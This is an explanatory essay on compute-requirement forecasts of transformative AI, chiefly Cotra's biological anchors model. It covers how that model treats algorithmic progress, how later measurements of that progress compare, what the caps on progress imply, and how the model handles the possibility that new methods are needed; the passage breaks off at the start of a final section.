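# Algorithmic progress and new paradigms in compute-requirement models of AI timelines

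## How does a compute-requirement model forecast transformative AI?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. One way to forecast when it might arrive is with a compute-requirement model. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much the best-funded developers will be able to buy in each future year, then looks for the first year in which they can buy enough. The best-known model of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The "biological anchors" are comparisons with brains, genomes and evolution, which she used to estimate how much computation training would need.

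These models measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by running it on many examples, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Training AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

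The research organisation Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, gives several reasons for forecasting from compute, even though AI also depends on data and ideas. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before those methods became competitive, and the missing ingredient was often computing power. The performance of neural networks also improves fairly regularly as training compute grows, and compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. However, Holden Karnofsky points out in his lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), that training also takes researchers, experiments and a way for a system to practise the important tasks a huge number of times, and that providing this practice could prove prohibitively difficult.

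### The rule

For any year t, the forecast is the probability that the following inequality holds:

**(2020 requirement) × (reduction from algorithmic progress by year t) ≤ (spending in year t) × (FLOP per dollar in year t)**

The left side is the compute needed to train a transformative model in year t. It starts from the 2020 requirement, which is the FLOP needed with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. This requirement allows for some new design work, because Cotra had in mind what researchers could achieve from that starting point in about two to five years of trying. Algorithmic progress then lowers the requirement, since it reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time. The right side is the compute a developer could afford for one training run.

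To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that training would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, and that by 2045 better methods have cut this by a factor of 100, to 10³⁰. Suppose also that in 2045 a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP and the largest budget for one run is $100 billion, or 10¹¹ dollars. That budget buys 10³⁰ FLOP, so 2045 is the first year in which a developer can afford the training run. If the 2020 requirement had been 10³⁵ FLOP, the 2045 requirement would be 10³³, which is 1,000 times more than the budget could buy.

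Nobody knows the 2020 requirement, so Cotra described it with a probability distribution. She used a single projected path for each of the other terms. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy, and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement roughly every two to three years, up to a limit. The probability for a given year is therefore the share of the requirement distribution that the largest training run could meet by then, given these trends.

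Forecasters often treat algorithmic progress as an increase in available compute rather than a reduction in the compute required. If algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since 2020, they leave the requirement at its 2020 level and count each FLOP a developer buys as 100. This adjusted total, called effective compute, is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of similar design, combines investment and hardware prices into "physical FLOP" before making any such adjustment. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, cites recent estimates that the physical compute of the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

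### The training formula

Most of Cotra's work went into the 2020 requirement. For the anchors on which she relied most, those based on neural networks, she calculated it as:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, whatever the speed of its hardware. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 architectures would be somewhat less efficient than a brain, so she centred F on 10¹⁶.

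P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thought that between 0.1 and 10 runs per second would be enough to match human speaking and reaction speeds. With F at 10¹⁶, a model would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

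Training a model requires K × P^α data points, where P is the number of parameters, K is a constant, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how quickly the data requirement grows with P. Cotra's central value for α was about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs roughly six times as many data points. A larger model also takes more compute to run on each data point, so raising F by one order of magnitude raises training compute by nearly two.

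H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective time, the model needs to get one meaningful piece of training feedback. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a research project might have to work for subjective months before anyone could tell a good attempt from a bad one. Each data point for the research model would then contain months of computation, compared with a second or less for the word predictor.

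Cotra works through a small example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game takes hours of play, so she sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size might be enough, which gives F = 10¹¹ and about 3 billion parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, that would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent this much on a program that learns games.

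Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the value of H for a transformative model, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one subjective second to several subjective years. The argument for long horizons is that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in people by selecting over whole generations, so it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. Shorter horizons may be enough, however, because human judges can reward a promising step without waiting for the final outcome, trainers can break a long task into short pieces of reasoning, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

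If training has to cover a mixture of horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, the timescales range from one second to about 32 years. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 subjective minutes to 4.4 subjective years.

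### Six anchors

Cotra split the range of H into three neural-network anchors, each covering three orders of magnitude. In subjective time, the short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 1.7 weeks, and the long horizon from there to about 32 years.

The genome anchor keeps the training formula, uses horizons of one to 32 years, and replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut.

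The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because machine learning needs far more experience than a person does. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time over about 10¹⁶ seconds. These assumptions give a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

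She then made one correction to all six. If a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already, so she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ and barely changed most of the others.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
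|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
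| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than every anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's subjective probabilities that each anchor describes the workable training run that needs the least compute. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious "naive default" and gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected some of the methods for shortening horizons to work. The medians come from combining whole probability distributions, so multiplying the central values, with K at 1,700, gives totals two to twenty times higher for the neural-network anchors.

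That discrepancy is small compared with the full range of the model's answer, which Cotra put at about 22 orders of magnitude in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The median is more stable than that range suggests. The three anchors that require the least compute hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range. Astral Codex Ten notes that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

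### The forecast

With 2020 methods at 2020 prices, nearly all of this was far too expensive. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon median would cost about $300 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast depends on how fast the trends make the training run affordable. On Cotra's best guesses, the probability that someone can afford it passes 50% in 2052. Epoch AI gives the probability as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

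These are probabilities that enough compute is attainable, not that transformative AI exists. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the near term, when other obstacles could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up 2020 methods. Her median for transformative AI itself was 2050, which looked late by 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and most of the error came from one term, algorithmic progress.

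That term is also the hardest to define, because it is unclear which term of the rule should change when researchers invent something. In the rule, the 2020 requirement stays fixed and research reduces the compute needed to meet it. But an invention could change any part of the formula behind that requirement. A more efficient architecture would lower F, a better learning algorithm might lower K or α, and a way of giving useful feedback sooner would shorten H. Cotra expected some progress on H. She thought horizons of a few subjective minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, and wrote that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time. On that approach, a new training method would shift weight from one anchor to another. The rule could equally well keep the weights fixed and lower the compute needed under the existing anchor. If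 the table's last row is correct, a new method might be what makes training feasible at all.

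## How did the 2020 report count improvements to existing methods?

Cotra divided algorithmic progress into two kinds. "Incremental" progress comes steadily, as researchers refine architectures and learning algorithms. "Breakthrough" progress reduces the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". A new architecture could count as either, depending on whether it somewhat reduced the compute needed for training or made an infeasible training run feasible.

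The rule counts only incremental progress as a reduction in required compute that grows from year to year. Cotra accounted for breakthroughs in the 2020 requirement, by judging how likely 2020 methods were to need an enormous amount of compute or to fail altogether. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she estimated how fast incremental progress would reduce the compute needed to train one by looking at how fast the compute needed for other tasks had fallen.

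### The ImageNet evidence

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute later neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off a wave of interest in the field. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared 16 networks, most of which they retrained from open-source code, and recorded how many FLOP each had used when it reached AlexNet's accuracy.

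After AlexNet, the efficiency record went to GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, then to MobileNet (11 times less), two versions of ShuffleNet (21 and 25 times less) and, in 2019, EfficientNet (44 times less). Across these six models, the required compute halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as much computation per pass. Hernandez and Brown credited several changes, including sparser connections, techniques that stabilise training, automated architecture searches and a better match between a network's size and its task.

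The factor of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts its parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four.

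ImageNet also showed the slowest progress of the tasks they examined. In translation, the transformer, a new architecture from 2017, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which implies that the compute required halved every six months. They found an eightfold gain in about a year for Go and a fivefold gain in two months for Dota, but warned that these gains came from single research groups over short periods.

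Cotra also cited Hernandez and Brown, who reported that commercial software for mixed-integer programs, a class of optimisation problems, had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Her other source was Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in the areas studied, including chess and physics simulation. Cotra did not examine Grace's results in detail, because most of them predate the boom in deep learning and are hard to convert into halving times. She relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

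### Why Cotra chose a slower rate

Cotra started from these figures and lengthened them to 2 to 3.5 years. Her main reason was that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Any savings for that model would have to carry over from work on other tasks, such as classifying images or modelling language. She also thought a transformative model might combine several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, so halving its training compute could require progress on all of them.

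Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might instead greatly understate progress in image classification over the period. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. They suspected that this kind of saving is often much larger than the kind they measured. For example, scaling up DQN, an earlier program that learned Atari games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

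This omission matters because nobody has built transformative AI yet, so the forecast depends on how fast the compute requirement falls before the first success. The ImageNet study measured how fast it fell afterwards. Some of the missing savings would count as breakthroughs in Cotra's scheme, but others might not, because a new method could cut the compute needed for the first transformative model by a factor of a hundred even if the model was already possible without it.

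Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three components, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the historical rates. Astral Codex Ten puts her rate at about 30% a year, far below the threefold gain in recent estimates. It attributes the difference to the choice of benchmark, arguing that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet-level image recognition, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. The ImageNet study gives this explanation little support. When Hernandez and Brown raised the target to the level of ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, the rate barely changed, with a halving time of 17 months.

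Astral Codex Ten also cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He argued that Cotra's model was overconfident partly because it used a single value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a probability distribution. Estimates already varied widely in 2020, from 13 months for optimisation software to 36 months at the slow end of Christiano's range, but the forecast included none of this variation.

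### Halving times and caps

Each anchor has its own halving time and its own cap on the total reduction from algorithmic progress. The last column below shows when a steady trend starting in 2020 would reach its cap.

| Anchor | Halving time | Equivalent reduction per year | Cap (orders of magnitude) | Steady trend reaches cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2× | 2 | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.3× | 2 | 2040 |
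| Genome | 3 years | 1.3× | 3 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4× | 3 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.4× | 4 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4× | 5 | 2053 |

At one halving every two years, the requirement falls tenfold in about 6.6 years and a thousandfold in about 20. Cotra's curve takes longer to fall a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, it starts close to a straight line, then flattens as it approaches the cap. The median for the medium-horizon anchor falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 3 × 10³¹ by 2100, and further research cannot lower it beyond that.

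The more demanding anchors generally have faster progress and higher caps. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the report in his newsletter, attributes this to an assumption that harder technical problems leave more room for algorithms to improve. He gives the range of caps as one to five orders of magnitude, although the smallest in Cotra's list is two. He also notes that a fixed cap is a simplification, because progress is more likely to slow than to stop.

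### What later researchers measured

Cotra knew of only two systematic measurements of algorithmic progress. Researchers have since published several more, and most show faster progress than she assumed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. Much of this spread arises because the studies count different things.

Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they work out how much of the growth in AI capabilities comes from extra training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in the same way, by subtracting the contribution of labour and capital from output growth. The method's weakness is that the remainder includes everything else that changed, such as better training data.

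The standard figure for language models comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho and several co-authors used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a reduction of about 2.7× a year, which other authors often round to 3×. The interval corresponds to 1.8× to 6.4× a year, close to the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The estimate includes improvements in the training text but excludes anything developers do to a model after pretraining.

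*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also cites a 2022 reanalysis of ImageNet by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found a halving time of 9 months. Their confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, a roughly sixfold range on a single benchmark, and includes the 16 months that Cotra started from.

A more recent estimate covers the whole of a model's development. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

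**C = k × ln F + b**

C is the model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, because each generation used one training method throughout. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

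The estimated reduction is 4× a year with the value of k from Llama 2, but 20× with the value from Llama 3.1. Statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×, so the data don't rule out Cotra's 1.4×. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether the rate differs between small and large training runs, and assumed that it doesn't.

In this equation, b includes the effects of better data, better post-training (the further training that developers give a model after pretraining), and reasoning training, which teaches a language model to work through long chains of steps before it answers. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and Ho and colleagues describe the arrival of these models as a "paradigm shift". Reasoning models often use more compute when they answer, but F includes only training compute. They excluded models they identified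 as distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The stronger model's compute contributes to the result but is not included in F.

The highest of these estimates also includes distillation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. It measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that each set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score, and fitted a trend line to them. The weighted average of these trends was a reduction of about 60× a year, and the median was 16×. Individual trends ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×. The author's overall estimate was 20×, with an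 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

A figure like this can include savings in training compute that are partly offset by higher running costs. In one of the post's examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model was a reasoning model that wrote much longer answers and cost more to run.

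Shah, also a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the same point about reasoning models in a discussion of the MIRI estimate. He added that later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and argued that such widely scattered results show that the method is unreliable. But he agreed that 3× a year is too low for catching up with an existing model.

| Measurement | What it holds fixed | Reduction per year | What counts as algorithmic progress |
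|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | Architecture, training settings and network size |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining performance of language models | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.4×) | Architecture, training methods and pretraining data |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) | All of these, plus post-training and reasoning training |
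| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16× or 60× | All of these, plus distillation |

The MIRI figure is the least suitable for Cotra's model because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and the first developer of transformative AI won't have one. The 2024 figure is closer to what her incremental term describes, since it covers a long period of refinements to one kind of training. The 6× figure is more relevant to the frontier but includes changes she might have classed as breakthroughs.

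Two further results suggest caution about rates much above 3×. Gundlach and co-authors separated the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score into cheaper hardware and better algorithms. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the algorithmic part was about 3× a year for models whose parameters are public. That figure measures running costs, though, and varies strongly with the score chosen. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Comparing an inefficient developer's model with a later one from an efficient developer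 could therefore show a large gain even if no one had invented anything in between.

All these rates come from training runs far smaller than those in Cotra's model, which would need about 10³⁴ FLOP on the medium-horizon anchor. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that scaling old methods up to match new ones may give a different factor from scaling new methods down to match old ones. Cotra's model requires scaling up, since it starts from the compute needed to reach transformative AI with 2020 methods. If the advantage of new methods grows with the size of the training run, existing measurements could understate how much compute they save. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that progress so far has helped large runs more than small ones, and calls the usual model, which assumes one rate for every scale, misspecified.

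### The exhausted cap

If algorithmic progress cut compute requirements threefold each year from 2020, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor's cap, a thousandfold reduction, in about 2026. It would have passed the caps for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in 2024, and would reach those for the long-horizon and evolution anchors in about 2028 and 2030. At Cotra's rate for the medium horizon, the reduction by late 2026 would be only about tenfold.

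The exact date is uncertain. Progress would reach the medium-horizon cap in about 2032 at the slow end of the confidence interval from Ho's 2024 study, and would have reached it in late 2023 at 6× a year. The count also partly overlaps with the baseline, because the 2020 requirement already allowed for roughly two to five years of design work. Starting the count after that period would move the 3× date to between 2028 and 2031. All of these dates are well before 2040, the earliest date that Cotra's halving time would allow.

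Once the curve reaches its cap, training costs can fall further only through cheaper hardware. A forecaster who updates the halving time but keeps the caps therefore gets several years of rapid algorithmic progress and then none. Nobody has proposed that AI research works this way. Anyone who recalculates with measured rates has to change the caps too, or explain why progress would stop.

The true requirement may have fallen much less than the benchmarks suggest. The studies measured image classification, text prediction and test scores, and nobody can check whether the compute needed to train a transformative model fell at the same rate. This was Cotra's original reason for choosing a slower rate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.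 If benchmark gains transfer poorly to the rest of that work, the medium-horizon cap could still be far off.

If the measured rate does apply, one explanation is that the caps were too low. By one analysis, optimisation software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is a factor of nearly 700,000, or 5.8 orders of magnitude, which is more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. But Hernandez and Brown describe this as the largest measured gain they knew of in a related field over that period, and note that the analysis came from the head of a company that sells such software.

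*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that sorts improvements in language models by type, offers some support for the idea of a ceiling. It argues that optimisations for a particular combination of hardware and model size always run out eventually. But it also describes this work as never-ending, because the hardware and the models keep changing. Cotra's caps apply to the whole sequence of techniques, which could have no limit even if each technique has one.

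The other explanation is that the measurements include the kind of progress Cotra called breakthrough. The 6× estimate includes training from human feedback and reasoning training, which the same essay puts in a separate category for changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Those two can't account for the 3× figure, which comes from pretraining up to 2023, but that figure may also include breakthroughs. According to a *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, most of the innovations that Gundlach and co-authors tested gave small gains, and most of the total came from a few whose benefits grow with scale, including the transformer.

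If the measured progress was incremental, forecasters should raise the cap and shorten the halving time. If much of it came from breakthroughs, they should leave some of it out of the yearly trend and instead adjust the 2020 requirement distribution, which is where Cotra accounted for the possibility that existing methods would not be enough. Including the same invention in both the trend and the distribution would count it twice.

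## How did the 2020 report count the need for new methods?

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs methods that nobody had in 2020 can express that belief in two ways in Cotra's 2020 distribution of compute requirements. They can put more weight on the high-compute anchors, long horizon and evolution, which amounts to claiming that 2020 methods would work, but only with an enormous amount of compute. Or they can increase the residual mass, the 10% probability that the requirement exceeds what every anchor predicts.

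In her AXRP interview, Cotra described two camps. One expected human-level AI as soon as a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. The other thought deep learning could never produce it and that it was perhaps 70 years away. Cotra wanted to develop a middle position by showing how training could take far more computation than running one brain without being many decades away.

### Weight on the expensive anchors

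Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She could see how someone might put the chance as low as about a third, but not much lower. If even the compute for this cautious "naive default" fell short, she thought it would be for some combination of two reasons.

One possibility is that optimisation techniques are fundamentally limited. Researchers train neural networks with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the latest examples. Some settings of a huge network's parameters might produce a transformative model, but for each of these there might be astronomically many dead ends, poor settings that no small change improves. SGD would then get stuck in a dead end, and so would any other technique that researchers could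 design in a few years.

The other possibility is that SGD works but the estimates are too small. The model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than a human brain, the brain might compute far more than Cotra assumed, or training might take orders of magnitude more than ten data points per parameter.

The same shift in weights can mean that optimisation is too limited and a new method is needed, or that the estimates are too low and more compute would be enough. For example, someone who expects SGD to fail and someone who thinks brains are vastly more powerful than Cotra assumed would both move weight from the long-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor or the residual.

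She saw no strong reason to be confident in either explanation. Simple variants of SGD had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour, including language modelling, which looked like an important part of many transformative tasks. The most obvious gap was that models did not clearly learn new skills quickly, but they might have been too small. By her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do. In 2020, a model that was too small would have looked much the same as one whose learning algorithm was too weak.

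The evolution anchor is based on the assumption that human-designed algorithms have barely improved on natural selection, starting from a random network of a few dozen neurons. Cotra thought researchers could do better than that, and that she could have argued for a lower anchor. She left it at 10⁴¹ FLOP partly to keep the report simple and partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which makes little sense when the evolution hypothesis assumes that optimisation works less well than SGD. She also expected some researchers to argue for far more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and wanted the anchor to give that possibility substantial weight. The evolution anchor therefore already includes some of the pessimism that a reader might expect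 in the residual.

Weight on an anchor with a high compute requirement can still add to the forecast in later years, because algorithmic progress lowers the requirement and hardware gets cheaper. If prices and spending follow Cotra's trends, the largest training run in 2100 could use slightly more than 10³⁵ FLOP. But the evolution anchor's median requirement in that year is still 10³⁶ FLOP, even after algorithmic progress has reached its cap, so less than half of the anchor's weight leads to an affordable training run this century. A higher cap would raise that share, and Cotra told AXRP that she had "basically nothing to go on" when she chose the caps.

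### The case for a small residual

Cotra thought a residual of 25% could be defensible. She did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments. Her question assumed that the necessary data and training environments were available, so it was narrower than whether 2020 methods would have led to transformative AI in practice. Doubts about whether anyone can build a rich enough simulated world for training are therefore not a reason to raise the residual.

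Part of Cotra's evidence was how little compute machine learning had needed for abilities that evolution also had to produce. Natural selection strongly favoured animals that could recognise objects and control their movements, and by 2020 neural networks had made substantial progress on both. Here she assumed that the nervous systems of our ancestors together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. (Her estimate for the evolution anchor itself uses 10²⁵.) AlphaStar's entire training run used 10²³ FLOP, about as much as evolution used in a thirtieth of a second. AlphaStar could play StarCraft, but if machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, it should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

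The comparison is good evidence about perception and control. It is weaker evidence about learning new skills as efficiently as people do, the ability Cotra considered critical, because no model had clearly shown that ability by 2020. The examples are also a selected sample. Object recognition and game playing are well known because machine learning succeeded at them, and a list of successes will make machine learning look efficient compared with evolution.

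Evolution also wasted computation in ways that researchers could avoid. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could support, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Reproductive success was often a noisy measure of an animal's abilities, whereas researchers could design environments that test for exactly the behaviour they want.

Her remaining argument was that the evolution anchor is extremely large, about 18 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run. That is enough compute to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any in 2020, on far more data than existing trends implied. Most experts never consider a training run like this, and Cotra doubted that even an expert could confidently predict its failure. An expert could therefore be very pessimistic about machine learning at any realistic budget and still accept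 that the evolution anchor would work. But if nobody can judge such a run, confidence that it would succeed is also unjustified. The argument rules out a very large residual, but it gives little reason to prefer a residual of 10% to one of 25%.

### If every anchor falls short

Cotra has given two accounts of what happens in the residual case. In the report, she made what she called a "somewhat conservative" assumption that if the 2020 requirement is larger than the evolution anchor predicts, nobody develops transformative AI this century. The calculation therefore leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough in, say, 2035 makes an impossible training run possible, and the forecast probability can never exceed 90%. Her charts show a distribution of compute requirements for the residual, but only as a visual aid, and its position doesn't affect the forecast.

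When asked about breakthroughs on AXRP, she gave a different answer. She said the probability that no anchor is enough starts at 10% in 2020 and tapers to 3% in 2100. This allows for new methods, but slowly. If the probability falls at a constant rate, the chance of a breakthrough is about 1.5% a year. The published forecast of 78% for 2100 is consistent with both accounts, because it is below the 90% ceiling of a fixed residual and the 97% ceiling of a tapering one.

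A short calculation shows how much the fixed version could leave out. Let R be the residual, and let h be the chance in any year that a breakthrough makes a transformative model affordable to train, if none has done so already. The probability omitted after n years is:

**R × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)**

If a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens in the 30 years from 2020 to 2050 is 26%, so a 10% residual adds 2.6 percentage points to the forecast. With a 3% chance each year, the probability is 60%, so a 25% residual adds 15 points. These yearly chances are illustrative.

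| Residual | Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Added by 2050 (percentage points) | Added by 2100 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 3% | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 25% | 1% | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| 25% | 3% | 15.0 | 22.8 |

These figures assume that a breakthrough makes training affordable immediately. If it only lowered the requirement to the range of the anchors, developers would still have to wait until they could afford that much compute. Only about half of the anchors' combined weight is on amounts of compute that developers could afford by 2050, so the 2.6 points would shrink to little more than one. On the same basis, Cotra's taper would add between one and two points by 2050.

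With a 10% residual, the omission is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model, but it matters more to someone who is pessimistic about 2020 methods. Suppose the published forecast of 47% by 2050 comes from the fixed version. If a sceptic raises the residual to 25% and shrinks every anchor in proportion, the forecast falls eight points to 39%. Adding breakthroughs at 3% a year raises the sceptic's forecast to 54%, slightly above the 53% that the same rate gives with a 10% residual, so the larger residual no longer lowers the forecast. At 1% a year, the sceptic's forecast is 46%, about four points below the 50% for the smaller residual.

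This bias toward late dates does limited harm when the forecast is used as a rough bound on how long transformative AI might take. Anyone who uses the median as a best guess has more reason to correct for it. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

### New methods inside the anchors

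Cotra's definitions do not separate the anchors from the residual by whether scaling up old methods is enough.

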